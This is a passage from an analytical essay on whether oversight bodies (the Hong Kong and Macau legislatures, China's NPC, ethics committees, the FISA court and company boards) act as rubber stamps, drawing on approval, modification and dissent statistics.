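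The effects of fear and selection are therefore hard to separate. The South China Morning Post analysed members' questions to the government and their non-binding motions, and found that the word "freedom" appeared about 13 times a year in the earlier term but only once in the entire later term. "Rights" appeared 45% less often per year. Members may have raised these subjects less often because they were afraid to, or because those chosen for their loyalty had no interest in them. Tik Chi-yuen, the centrist, wanted to propose a motion on political reform but gave up after many people expressed concerns, including that it would be futile.

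The government's proposals also changed. In 2003 it had failed to pass a national security bill after more than 500,000 people marched against it. Later chief executives agreed that the law was important but said they had to wait for a suitable time because they expected opposition. The bill was not submitted again until 2024, when it passed unanimously, so an approval rate for the two decades in between would not have counted it.

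The setter model predicts such bolder proposals when reviewers move closer to the proposer. But the case does not show how much of the earlier restraint was due to the legislature, because the government also had reason to fear street protests, and by 2024 the security law had changed both the legislature and the threat of protest.

### Private meetings and government amendments

Members of the new council rejected the label "rubber stamp", and some said officials consulted them before introducing policies. Chief Executive John Lee started regular "antechamber exchanges", where officials and members talk informally. Tommy Cheung of the Liberal Party, who asked only five formal questions in four years, told the South China Morning Post that he put his questions to officials directly and saw no need to wait for a council meeting.

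Outsiders can't tell how often these conversations change a proposal, but they can see some changes to bills after submission. During the 2020–21 session, for example, the government agreed to limit annual rent increases for subdivided flats to 10% instead of 15%, which Leung cited as a response to lawmakers. The government made this concession after the democrats had left the legislature.

According to the council's annual report, the government made more than 1,800 amendments to 65 bills during the 2022–2025 term, nearly half of them in response to members' views. The national security bill alone received 91. Members asked the government 2,000 questions about that law, and their subcommittee began work before the public consultation ended, according to China Daily (2024).

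These numbers suggest that members read the bills. They are weaker evidence of independence, because the government proposed the amendments itself and could decline any suggestion it disliked. A member's suggestion can also make a law stricter, so even a substantive amendment may not have restrained the government.

The council offered almost no resistance in its other work in 2025. Its public works subcommittee recommended all 28 government proposals it examined, and its subcommittee for senior civil service posts recommended all 18 it examined. Officials also tabled 180 regulations that would stand unless members acted to change them, and nobody moved to amend any.

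### The bill that Hong Kong's members refused

On 10 September 2025 the council voted down the Registration of Same-sex Partnerships Bill at second reading, by 71 votes to 14 with one abstention. The bill would have recognised same-sex partnerships and given couples some rights over medical and after-death matters. It was the only bill the council rejected that term.

The government had introduced the bill because a court ruling required it to act. Normally it could have sounded out members, found that most were opposed and not introduced the bill. The ruling made that much harder, so a bill with little support reached the floor, where the members' real views became visible. This fits the theory that proposers usually win because they choose what to submit, since here the government had lost much of that choice.

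Objecting was also unusually safe. A member who knew that most colleagues opposed the bill did not risk dissenting alone, and opposing it did not align her with the democrats. The council's leadership was not displeased. In his foreword to the annual report, Leung wrote that the result reflected mainstream public opinion, though he cited no survey, and that it showed the branches of government could check one another.

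The refusal proves that vetted members can reject a government bill, but it is much weaker evidence that they would reject one the government had freely chosen and badly wanted. Members who shared conservative views on marriage could vote this bill down without challenging the government's main aims, and their patrons had selected them for political loyalty, not for their opinions on every social question. A refusal on policing, elections or the budget would be stronger evidence, but members proposed no amendments to the 2025 budget.

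### The new term in 2026

A new council took office on 1 January 2026, when all 90 members swore an oath before John Lee, as RTHK's *Lawmakers sworn in for new Legco term* (2026) reported. According to The Standard, 40 were newcomers, and 30% also sat in China's legislature or its main political advisory conference, the highest share since the council was established.

The council had passed only four bills by late June (The Standard, *LegCo chief Starry Lee releases video marking eighth legislatures first six months*). By 8 July the government had submitted 15, four of them that day, and members had finished examining six (郭, 2026, *立法會半年審議15法案 財委會批31項目 陳國基：行政立法高效配合*). The previous term probably started slowly too. The council passed 43 bills in 2025, 34 in 2024 and, according to the Hong Kong Yearbook, 35 in 2023, which leaves about 18 of the term's bills for 2022.

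Neither period had an organised opposition that could explain the slow start. The number of bills passed depends heavily on how many the government is ready to submit, so weaker review can't explain all of the earlier rise in output.

Members still criticised bills. In May, the property industry's representative, who was also an executive director of a large developer, spoke against a higher tax on homes worth more than HK$100 million. He warned that sales of such homes had fallen from 32 in January to nine in April, according to The Standard's *LegCo passes bill for increasing $100m properties stamp duty to 6.5pc* (2026). The council passed the bill anyway, and the new rate applied from 26 February, before the vote.

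A larger bill gave the government powers to speed up building in the Northern Metropolis, an area covering about a third of Hong Kong. The government submitted it on 8 July, hoping to pass it by the end of the year. According to UDN's *香港立法會通過首個單一特定區域專屬法例*, the council approved it on a show of hands, about six weeks ahead of that target. The Standard's *LegCo passes Northern Metropolis Development Bill to streamline procedures* reported that the amendments came from the government. The law lets the chief executive and his cabinet fill in the details through regulations, which members had not seen when they approved the bill. Officials planned to bring the regulations to the council in January.

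Some approvals need no political explanation. Hong Kong finished updating its colonial-era laws in November 2026, partly through three omnibus bills of more than 750 pages each. Members held 13 committee meetings on the bills, according to *Adaptation of laws completed* (2026), an average of more than 170 pages per meeting. Much of this work aligned old laws with Hong Kong's present constitutional status, so the pace is less alarming than it would be for new policy. A careful and independent legislature might have passed these bills just as easily.

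Hong Kong's government also publishes a list of the bills it intends to submit, which makes a few abandoned proposals visible. The Standard's *New Huanggang Port and fire services bills added* reported that the July update listed 25 bills, including seven additions, and that four others had been dropped. Macau's government submitted seven of the eight bills it had planned for 2025. Macau Daily Times' *Gov't completes 90% of annual legislative agenda, one bill rolled over* (2025) reported that the government held back the eighth, on regulating certain businesses, to consult the public. An approval rate would exclude all five missing bills, and the lists do not show whether legislators' objections contributed to their absence.

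### Macau's appointed minority

Macau, the other Chinese city with its own legislature under "one country, two systems", mixes appointed and elected members in one chamber. In the 2013–2017 term, voters directly elected 14 of the assembly's 33 members, professional and interest groups chose 12, and the chief executive appointed seven. Jang (2018), in *Parliamentary Representation in the Macau Special Administrative Region*, analysed all 82 recorded votes from that term.

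The assembly passed 67 of the proposals and rejected 15, or 18%. Jang concludes that it was not just a rubber stamp. But these totals combine the government's proposals with members' proposals, so the majority may have been rejecting the opposition's ideas rather than the chief executive's.

The differences between members are better evidence. Jang used members' votes to place them on a scale from government to opposition. Most appointed members were close to the assembly's two leading officers, at the government end, while directly elected members tended towards the opposition end. Appointed members were also less likely to abstain. Appointment made loyalty likely but did not guarantee it, as one appointee, the property tycoon Fong Chi Keong, stood apart from the rest and was well known for criticising the executive.

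Seven votes out of 33 are too few to control an assembly, but ten of the 82 decisions had a margin of only one or two votes. A small group of dependable members can decide votes that close.

In Macau, 46 of the 67 successful proposals (69%) passed without a no vote, compared with 77% in Thailand. Unanimity is much easier in a small assembly, so these similar rates imply that open opposition was much rarer in the Thai assembly. If members voted independently, Macau's rate would require each of its 32 regular voters to oppose about 1.2% of these proposals, while Thailand's would require each of 248 members to oppose only about 0.1%. Members influence one another, so these figures are not estimates of their private doubts.

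### The National People's Congress

Lower-level congresses elect the nearly 3,000 members of China's National People's Congress, and the Communist Party controls the nominations. The full congress has never voted down a bill. Members sometimes show discontent, most famously in 1992, when about a third of them voted against the Three Gorges Dam, abstained or did not vote, but the project still went ahead.

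Objections have had more effect before the final vote. The full congress was due to consider a draft property law in 2006, but leaders took it off the agenda after left-wing critics attacked its protection of private wealth. The congress passed a revised version in 2007. An approval rate would include this as one success but would not show the year's delay.

The congress's Standing Committee, a much smaller body that handles most legislation between the annual sessions, did reject a government bill in April 1999. The bill would have amended the Highway Law so that a fuel tax could replace road charges. Of the committee's 154 members, 77 voted for it, six voted against and 42 abstained. Passage required 78 votes, a majority of the full membership, so the bill failed by one vote. The committee passed a later version in October.

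Only six members had openly opposed the bill, which would have passed by 77 to 6 if the committee had counted only yes and no votes. The committee's voting rule gave cautious members a way to stop a proposal without voting against it, much as the rule in Turkey's parliament did for those who abstained on the American troop deployment. In Thailand, the five votes in the table drew 38 abstentions in total, but no bill came close to being blocked. Counting abstentions against a proposal would help only if enough members were willing to abstain.

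Jang's survey of research on authoritarian legislatures also cites Truex, who found that policy proposals from members of China's congress match residents' concerns. Members can therefore pass on information about what people want even if they almost never refuse what the leadership wants. Malesky and Schuler, whom Jang also cites, report that delegates' behaviour in Vietnam's National Assembly depends largely on how they obtained their seats.

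### Official majorities in British colonies

British colonial governments often avoided defeat in the legislative council by giving a majority of its seats to official members, most of them civil servants who had to vote as the government told them. The governor also sat on the council and chose many of the unofficial members, such as local merchants and lawyers, who filled the remaining seats. Hong Kong's council worked like this for most of its colonial history and had no elected members until 1985.

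The government could win every vote even if everyone else opposed it, as in the five-member panel where three members never objected. Kuwait's arrangement is a weaker version because its ministers vote in the assembly but do not form a majority.

Such a council's approval was therefore no evidence that a proposal had support outside the government. The votes of the unofficial members were more informative, particularly when all of them objected. The governor could still pass the bill, but he then knew that he had failed to persuade even the advisers he had picked.

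## Research ethics committees and the United States surveillance court

Research ethics committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decide many similar cases, and their records often separate refusals from requests for changes. Legislatures, by contrast, vote on bills that have little in common and may pass only a few dozen in a year. A university often appoints the committee that judges its own researchers, but the executive branch does not choose the surveillance court's judges.

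### Who sits on an ethics committee

American institutions that experiment on animals with federal money must have an animal care and use committee, which reviews each experiment's written plan, or protocol. The institution's chief executive appoints the members. Public Health Service rules require at least five, including a veterinarian, a scientist who works with animals, a person whose main concerns are not scientific and a person with no ties to the institution. An institution can meet these rules with one outsider and add as many of its own researchers as it likes.

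*Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) is based on the committee membership lists of 21 leading research institutions. On average, 67% of members were animal researchers, 15% were veterinarians, 8% were non-scientists with ties to the institution, and 10% were outsiders. Animal researchers chaired 93% of the committees. At Vanderbilt University, one of the 30 members came from outside.

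Research ethics committees decide by majority, so the researchers on them can usually outvote the other members. A researcher on the committee will also need her colleagues' approval for her own protocols later, and they can see how she votes. Hansen and colleagues think this discourages criticism. The director in Warther's model has a similar reason to keep quiet, but she fears the chief executive rather than her fellow directors.

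Two of the three authors were affiliated with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments. Their counts come from documents the institutions filed with the government, so the affiliation is more a reason to be careful with their interpretation than with their counts. They did not test whether committees with more researchers approve more protocols, but suggested that others do so.

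In one study, committees had approved 98% of their own protocols, but second committees judged the same protocols more harshly. Federal audits also found that committees often approved protocols that broke federal standards. The audits are better evidence of weak review than the 98% approval rate because they compared the approved protocols with a standard.

The question a committee has to answer also affects how often it refuses. Hansen (2012) points out in *Institution animal care and use committees need greater ethical diversity* that nobody specifically told the American committees whether to weigh an experiment's benefits against the harm to the animals. A committee that checks only pain relief and housing can make almost any protocol acceptable by asking for improvements in both. If it also asked whether the experiment was worth doing, it would sometimes have to reject proposals.

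Other countries give outsiders more seats. According to Hansen and colleagues, unaffiliated laypeople and animal welfare experts must make up half of each animal committee in Sweden and a third in Australia.

Committees for research on humans vary too in who runs them. Some belong to the university or faculty whose staff they review, as at the Karl Landsteiner University in Austria and the Faculty of Tropical Medicine at Mahidol University in Thailand. In England a national body, the Health Research Authority, runs the committees and its board monitors their performance, according to its *Annual report* for 2023–24. An English university therefore has much less control over who reviews its researchers.

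### Few refusals, many revisions

Human research ethics committees seldom refuse studies but often send them back. The Spanish figures below come from *Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications*, the Kyrgyz ones from *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* and the Thai ones from *Ethical issues in research involving minority populations*. The British figures come from the Health Research Authority's records of applications that went to a full committee.

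| Committees | Approved at first review | Sent back for changes or deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2015 | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| La Rioja, Spain, 2019–2020 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| One committee in Kyrgyzstan, 2018–2022 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Mahidol University, Thailand | Under 5% | 95% | 2% |

Most of the British approvals in the second column came with conditions. Only 5% of applicants received unconditional approval, and another 5% were refused.

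In France, 25 committees rejected 16 of 1,143 protocols (1.4%) in 1994, according to *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees and characteristics of biomedical research*. Applicants withdrew another 48. Some may have done so because they expected a refusal, and others because they lost their funding or changed their plans. Only 31% of the approved protocols went through without a request for changes.

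Applications can also fail without a formal refusal on the merits. *The role of institutional ethics committees in Austria* covers six years at the Karl Landsteiner University, where about 2% of projects got a positive vote at once and 68% got a preliminary one. The committee turned back 53 projects on formal grounds, such as missing documents or a topic outside its remit, and for unknown reasons the applicants never resubmitted them.

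Refusals are rare in these records partly because a committee that can ask for changes has little need to refuse. The reviewer in the setter model who can amend the offer of 6 down to 3 is in the same position. The applicant has already spent months on the study and would rather rewrite a consent form than abandon it. Suppose a very strict committee receives 100 applications. Ten are sound, 87 have faults the applicants can fix, and three have faults they can't. The committee will send back 87 and refuse three. A lax committee that overlooked most of the faults might refuse the same number.

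The British committees, which are run by a national body, refuse applications about as often as the local ones in the table. This suggests that refusals can be rare even when researchers' own institutions don't pick the reviewers. This evidence is weak because the committees see different kinds of study, and the British figure leaves out simpler applications that never reach a full committee.

### How much do the revisions change?

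Research ethics committees request many revisions. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval* evaluated a British project in which ethics officers advised the committees. The committees asked 88% of applicants for revisions before the project and 92% during it, and the number of requests per application went from 6.4 to 6.7.

Many of the requests were small. One committee withheld approval until the applicant rewrote the patient information sheet in "a less Americanised format" and added a standard clause to the consent form. On 250 points, the officers also recorded whether the committee agreed with them. Of these, 132 concerned documents for participants, 76 ethical issues and 42 the study itself.

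A change to a document can still matter a great deal. Correcting an information sheet that understates a serious risk may be the most useful thing a committee does, because participants can then refuse for themselves. The categories in the log don't distinguish such a correction from a spelling change.

In Kyrgyzstan, at least some of the committee's recommendations were about more than paperwork. 46% were about collecting, protecting and storing data, 27% about participants' protection and rights, and 27% about the study's design. All three applications that the committee sent back for full reconsideration had design problems.

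Revisions also take time. The median French protocol took 16 days to approve if the committee wanted no changes, 27 days with minor changes and 48 days with major ones. British reviews take about as long, with a median in early 2026 of 30 days for commercial studies and 27 for others, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*. An applicant who knows that a careless protocol will delay approval by a month has a reason to write a better one, and that effect would not appear in any count of revisions.

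These figures show that committees do not simply approve every proposal unread. They are much weaker evidence about whether a committee would stop a harmful study that its own institution badly wanted, because members can spend an hour on the wording of a consent form without asking whether the study should happen.

### How the surveillance court works

Congress set up the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after a Senate committee investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies. Its eleven judges also serve on ordinary federal trial courts. The chief justice appoints them to seven-year terms without needing anyone's consent. They take turns spending a week on duty in Washington.

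The surveillance court's judges decide most cases on paper, without a hearing. When they do hold a hearing, it is one-sided, or *ex parte*, because the surveillance target cannot know about the request. Those present include at least the Justice Department lawyer who wrote the application and a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance.

Before that, the court's staff lawyers examine a draft. Walton wrote in 2013 that they spoke to the government every day by secure telephone and met its lawyers as often as two or three times a week. Until 2009 the court had its offices inside the Justice Department's headquarters.

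### More than 99.9% approved

The yearly totals in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, by the privacy group EPIC, add up to 38,169 applications between 1979 and 2015. The court rejected 17 of these in whole or in part, an approval rate of 99.96%.

The court sided with the government even more often in its early years. It rejected none of the 15,247 applications the government presented between 1979 and 2002, and it changed hardly any. The Department of Justice (1997) reported 839 applications and 839 orders for 1996, all as requested. One of the few changes came in 1980, when the court altered an order to authorise something the government had not asked for.

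In 2002 the surveillance court approved two applications with changes that the government disliked. The government appealed, and a higher court ordered the judges to grant the applications as submitted. The judges still modified 79 applications and rejected four the following year.

### Two official counts of the same cases

Since the law changed in 2015, two official bodies have published figures on the surveillance court. The Justice Department counts only final applications, as it always has, while the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also includes drafts. If the government drops a draft because the court has warned that it would not grant it, the Administrative Office records a denial, but the Justice Department records nothing because the government never filed a final application.

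The two methods give very different pictures of the same year. For 2017, the Justice Department reported 1,349 final applications for surveillance or searches, with no denials and 154 modifications, as FPRI's *The 2017 FISA Reporting Season Has Ended* (2018) noted. The Administrative Office's method produced 353 modifications and 71 full or partial denials. For all types of application together, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 26 full denials and 50 partial ones. (The blog emptywheel's lower figure of 18 outright rejections seems to leave out some types.)

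The table uses the Administrative Office's method and covers surveillance and searches only. EPIC compiled the figures up to 2023.

| Year | Proposed applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in whole or in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,485 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| 2019 | 863 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 2020 | 489 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
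| 2021 | 391 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 2022 | 358 | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 2023 | 363 | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 2024 | 308 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 2025 | 257 | 61% | 32% | 7% |

In 2025, the latest year with published figures, the court granted 157 of 257 proposals unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The department's letter to Congress now includes both this count and its own count of final applications, of which the government filed 254. The difference of three matches the number of full denials. The government probably dropped those three proposals when it heard that the judge would refuse them.

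The letter gives a starker example from the government's three requests for business records that year. The department reported that the court had modified none of the final applications, while the Administrative Office reported that the court had modified all three.

The new figures are not evidence that the judges became stricter in 2016, because the new way of counting took full effect that year. EPIC's *US Courts Release Revised Report on FISA* (2017) stated that scrutiny had "increased substantially" and that the court had denied more applications in 2016 than in the previous 36 years. A note in EPIC's later table mentions the change in counting and adds that earlier years probably also had many more denials and modifications than were reported.

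### Were the judges right about the changes?

In 2013, Walton defended the court by saying that 24.4% of matters changed after it stepped in. For that whole year, the Justice Department counted 34 modifications among 1,588 applications, or 2%. Later figures support Walton, because the court has modified at least 21% of proposals and denied others in every year since 2016.

Judges still make this argument. James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, said at a privacy conference in March 2026 that it was no rubber stamp and required changes to about 20% of applications. Swift (2026), in *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*, reported his examples of questions judges ask, such as how the government knows that the target, not his wife, will use a computer. The official figure for 2025 is higher than 20%.

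Law professor Stephen Vladeck told the technology magazine CIO that Walton's number was "practically useless" without more detail about what the court had pushed back on, and that he doubted the pushback was very forceful.

The Administrative Office counts a proposal as modified only if the change is substantive, such as shortening the surveillance, changing the description of a target or tightening the rules on what agencies may do with the information they collect. But a new duty to report back to the court also counts, and that may leave the surveillance itself unchanged. Partial denials are stronger evidence of scrutiny, because the judge approved some targets, places or methods and refused others. Partial and full denials together made up 7% of proposals in 2025, about the same as the Spanish ethics committee's refusal rate.

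The official count also misses some of the court's influence. The Administrative Office does not count a modification if a judge's questions lead the government to add facts to an application but the proposed order stays the same. Walton's 24.4% included such changes.

Daily contact with the court's staff could also help the government by showing its lawyers how much the judges will tolerate. If the lawyers had learned this, their drafts should need few changes by now. But the court changed or refused 23% of drafts in 2016 and 39% in 2025, so either the lawyers have not learned the judges' limits or those limits keep changing.

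### One side, one appointing official

Senator Ron Wyden has called the surveillance court's procedure "the most one-sided legal process in the United States". Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that any group that meets in secret and hears from only one side risks capture.

*Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp* (2018) accepts that one-sided hearings have drawbacks but argues that lopsided results are normal for such hearings and not unique to this court. Suppose the government is clearly right in 90 of 100 disputes, and the other ten could go either way. In an ordinary lawsuit, the opponents would settle the 90 clear cases, and the government would win about half of the ten that reached a judge. In a one-sided hearing there is no opponent to settle with, so all 100 reach the judge, and the government wins about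 95 even though the judge applies the same standard.

Since 2015, Congress has required the court to appoint an outside adviser, known as an *amicus curiae*, when an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds an appointment inappropriate. In 2024 the surveillance court and its appeal court made seven such appointments, while the government submitted 352 applications. The court therefore still hears only the government's side on nearly all applications.

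Other critics worry that the chief justice, who appoints all eleven judges, could choose people who share his views on security. The three chief justices since 1978 have all been conservative Republicans. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expected a group of like-minded judges to drift towards more extreme positions, since they hear no opposing argument.

The Justice Department submits the surveillance court's applications, but the chief justice picks its judges. The department can't dismiss them or promise them another term, and they already have jobs for life on their own courts. They still approve almost every final application. A proposer evidently doesn't need to appoint its reviewers to get an approval rate near 100%, if it can choose which cases to bring and hear the reviewers' doubts before filing. The court can't be used to measure how much difference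 appointment by the proposer would make, because the Justice Department has never picked its judges.

### Errors that the judges could not see

The government controls nearly all the information that the surveillance court's judges receive, and it has repeatedly misinformed them. In May 2002 the court complained that officials had given it wrong information in more than 75 applications. In 2006 it allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2009 it found that the government had repeatedly misdescribed how it was using them. According to Judge Reggie Walton, the court had always required detailed information about this programme and examined it more closely than ordinary requests.

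The court had approved all four applications that led to Collyer's order of December 2019. To find out whether that case was unusual, the Justice Department's inspector general examined a sample of 29 other applications. In March 2020 he reported that the FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and that the other 25 all contained apparent errors or claims that the files did not adequately support. The department later told the court that it considered very few of these errors material.

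The judges' defence is compatible with these findings. A careful judge can send back an application that doesn't explain why a target would use a particular computer, but she can't tell when an FBI agent has left out a fact that would have helped the target, because the only people who know about it work for the government. An outside adviser on a point of law is unlikely to find it either. The modification rate is therefore good evidence that the court examines the government's applications, but no evidence that their contents are true.

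The number of proposed applications also fell 83%, from 1,485 in 2016 to 257 in 2025. The steepest yearly fall, of 43%, came in 2020, just after Collyer's order. The FBI may have stopped bringing weak cases because it expected harder questions, which would be an anticipated reaction. But the decline began before the scandal, and the pandemic may have contributed to the fall in 2020. Agencies can also watch foreigners abroad under Section 702, a separate programme in which the court approves general rules once a year and never sees individual targets. If some of the surveillance moved there, the court lost influence over it without refusing or approving the change.

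## Company boards and their directors' votes

Most company boards meet in private and don't publish their records, whereas legislatures publish their votes and the surveillance court now publishes its refusals. Researchers have usually had to compare a board's membership with what later happened to the company. Two important exceptions are a group of eleven Israeli companies, which let researchers read their full minutes, and China, which requires listed companies to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains.

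### How directors get their seats

Shareholders formally elect the directors of an American company, but the company usually draws up the list of candidates. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2016) noted that in most of these elections shareholders can only vote yes or abstain. Stock exchange rules adopted after a 2002 accounting reform law reduced the chief executive's direct influence on nominations. Even so, *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) reports that chief executives at least approve the list and that shareholders almost always elect the candidates on it.

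Directors generally count as independent if they have no significant business ties to the company. This label does not show who recommended them. American companies have had to disclose that since 2003, but most don't. In *Searching For Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023) looked up 20,746 independent directors who joined boards in the decade from 2010, and found who had recommended only 5,330 of them, or about 26%. Search firms had recommended 44% of that group, other independent directors 30% and the chief executive 15%. About 18% of the directors recommended by search firms already had a direct connection to the chief executive.

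Directors recommended by the chief executive later drew more opposition from shareholders than those recommended by independent directors. The chief executive's choices had not drawn more opposition on other boards in the past, so Ferri and colleagues suspect that the recommendation itself affects how a director behaves. They warn that their study can't establish cause, because boards choose directors to suit the company's circumstances and most companies did not disclose who had recommended their directors.

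### Who sets the agenda

Management usually decides what a board votes on. In a 2004 survey of 204 Chinese companies, chairmen had put 88% of proposals on the agenda, and managers and large shareholders had sponsored the rest. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) reports that the Israeli boards in its sample received more than one option in only about 1% of their decisions.

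Directors sometimes preferred not to be given more options. At one company, people involved in the accounts disagreed about which assumptions to use, and management asked the board to pick between two sets. The directors refused and told the parties to agree on one. They chose a set themselves only after the dispute had lasted months.

Some major decisions never reached a vote. One Israeli company lost a main strategic partner and had to find another. The chief executive kept the board informed about his negotiations, picked the new partner and then told the directors why. Two meetings later he asked them to approve the legal papers. This would count as one routine approval in an approval rate, although the chief executive had already made the decision that mattered.

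Management also prepares most of what directors read. At another of the companies, the chief executive regularly reported operating figures to the board, but stopped after they kept getting worse.

Companies in the United States and other major markets do not publish how each director voted. Secrecy lets directors argue without embarrassing the company. It also suits management, because investors and lenders who learned of a split vote would infer that someone who had seen the board papers was worried.

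### What the Israeli minutes show

The Israeli government held a large stake in all eleven companies and owned nine of them outright. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach read one year of minutes from each company, from between 2007 and 2009. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, ran to 4,758 pages and recorded what each person said. The boards and committees made 1,422 decisions and heard 1,037 updates that required no decision.

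The boards voted against management's proposal in 0.9% of decisions and accepted only part of it in another 1.5%, or about one decision in 40 altogether. (The study's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but in the body of the paper that figure is the share of decisions that were not unanimous, averaged across the companies.) About a quarter of the decisions were formalities, such as approving minutes. Excluding these formalities, the boards departed from management's proposal about 3% of the time.

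| Subject | Items discussed | Board asked for more information | Board changed the proposal or took the lead | Decisions that departed from management's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and contracts | 685 | 18% | 12% | 2.0% |
| Business | 587 | 11% | 7% | 1.0% |
| Finance | 363 | 13% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Formalities | 361 | 0% | 1% | 0.6% |
| Staff and benefits | 463 | 9% | 14% | 4.5% |

The boards were much more active than their votes suggest. One board spent two meetings working out which employees should get a company car, and of what type. The boards slightly modified a proposal about 125 times but departed from management's proposal in only about 35 votes, so most of the modifications can't have counted as departures. Apart from formalities, the rate of departure was lowest on business matters, where the stakes were probably often highest.

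Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach emphasise that in 63% of meetings the board asked for more information, took some initiative, or declined to follow the chief executive. An average meeting dealt with about six items, however, and the boards did one of these things on 19% of items. If such actions were spread randomly, about 72% of six-item meetings would include at least one. The 19% figure is therefore a better guide to how closely the boards examined what they were given.

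Researchers read the minutes of company board meetings in Israel and found that votes were unanimous in 97.5% of decisions. Directors often disagreed during the discussion, and many who were still in the minority at the end voted with the majority anyway. Wallop Tangkananuwat described a similar custom in Thailand's appointed assembly, but his word was the only evidence for it.

Those arguments did not always change the result. At two companies the directors thought the chief executive's budget was much too high. One board made its chief executive prepare a new one with large cuts. At the other, the chief executive replied that interfering with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence in him, and the directors approved the budget. Prime ministers use the same tactic when they attach a confidence vote to a bill.

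Government ministers, not the chief executives, appointed these directors, and in practice reappointment did not depend on how well the director or the company performed. A chief executive could not sit on his own company's board, although he attended nearly every meeting. The directors still approved almost everything, as the surveillance court's judges do.

The sample of eleven companies, mostly state-owned, is small and unusual. Directors received only $185 to $350 per meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors in private companies to be more active. The minutes also don't cover conversations between directors and the chief executive outside the boardroom, where objections may have ended some proposals before they reached the agenda.

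### How rarely Chinese directors dissent

China has required listed companies to disclose directors' dissent since 2004, including the dissenter's name and reasons. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case from 2004 to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings, by their estimate about 0.6% of all board meetings. At the 2004 survey's average of 3.6 proposals per meeting, independent directors dissented on roughly one proposal in 400. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented at all in those nine years.

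The Israeli boards split about ten times as often as the Chinese ones, though the Israeli count includes all directors, not just independent ones. Disclosure may explain part of the gap. In China, dissent almost always led the securities regulator to investigate, and the company's shares fell by about 2% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, so management had a strong reason to settle objections before the vote. For this reason, Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, suspect that Chinese boards show less dissent than boards elsewhere would.

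Boards passed 92% of the contested proposals. The typical board had nine members, three of them independent, so the other six could pass a proposal even if all three objected. In most cases only one director dissented. A no vote was mainly useful as a warning to shareholders, banks and the regulator, who could see it only because the law made it public.

Directors very rarely dissented. When they did, they objected most often to investments and takeovers (30% of contested proposals) and to deals with related parties such as the controlling shareholder (16%). Insiders can use both kinds of proposal to enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. Dissent was also more common at companies with poor profits and at those to which related parties owed a lot of money.

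### Who objects, and when

Jiang and colleagues compared independent directors who voted on the same proposal, where at least one objected and at least one approved. Since the proposal and the company were the same, any difference in their votes must come from the directors themselves. Comparing directors across companies would be misleading, because a strict director may have joined a well-run company that gives her little to object to.

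On these split votes, about 34% of independent directors dissented. Directors were more likely to dissent if they were younger, had more favourable or neutral press coverage, or sat on more boards. They were less likely to if they had a social tie to the chairman, chief executive or owner, such as having worked for the same employer. Lawyers dissented the most, probably because they best understood the legal risks, and directors who were chief executives or chairmen of other companies dissented the least.

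Chinese directors may serve at most two three-year terms, so only those in their first term need the company's support for reappointment. Jiang and colleagues used this limit to study how the hope of reappointment affects directors' votes. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term directors voting on the same proposal. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for experience, measured by how long each director had served in the industry.

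When Jiang and colleagues compared directors across companies instead, first-term directors were no less likely to dissent than second-term directors. They think this is because management avoids submitting dubious proposals to directors who are ready to object. If they are right, second-term directors influence the agenda as well as the vote, and management's restraint would be an anticipated reaction. The voting data cannot confirm this explanation, because the companies did not disclose the proposals they held back.

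Other evidence suggests that directors are loyal to the particular person who appointed them. The published version of *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* reports that dissent was more likely once the chairman who had appointed the director was gone, and also in the 60 days before a chairman left. A director has less reason to keep quiet when the person who appointed her can no longer do anything for her. But a chairman may leave because the company is in trouble, and a troubled company may produce worse proposals, which could explain the dissent instead. Jiang and colleagues' finding about social ties does not have this weakness, because they compared directors who faced the same proposal.

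In an earlier version of the study, Ma and Khanna found that even directors who dissented usually gave mild, subjective reasons and rarely criticised management openly.

### What dissent does to a career

Warther assumes that a director can lose her seat for objecting. In the Chinese records, 10.7% of dissenters left before the end of their term, compared with 7.1% of other directors on the same boards. That difference was statistically significant only among younger and less well-known directors. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of non-dissenters. Some dissenters may have left because they no longer wanted to be associated with the company, but they were not giving up directorships in general, because those with seats on several boards left their other boards no faster than their colleagues did.

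Dissent could also help a career. In the three years after dissenting, directors gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues who had not dissented. This benefit went mainly to little-known directors, those with no press coverage or no other board seats. An 11-point lower chance of reappointment is an expected loss of 0.11 seats, so in terms of seats alone, the average gain and loss roughly balanced. But the possible loss came first, and a director could not be sure of the gain.

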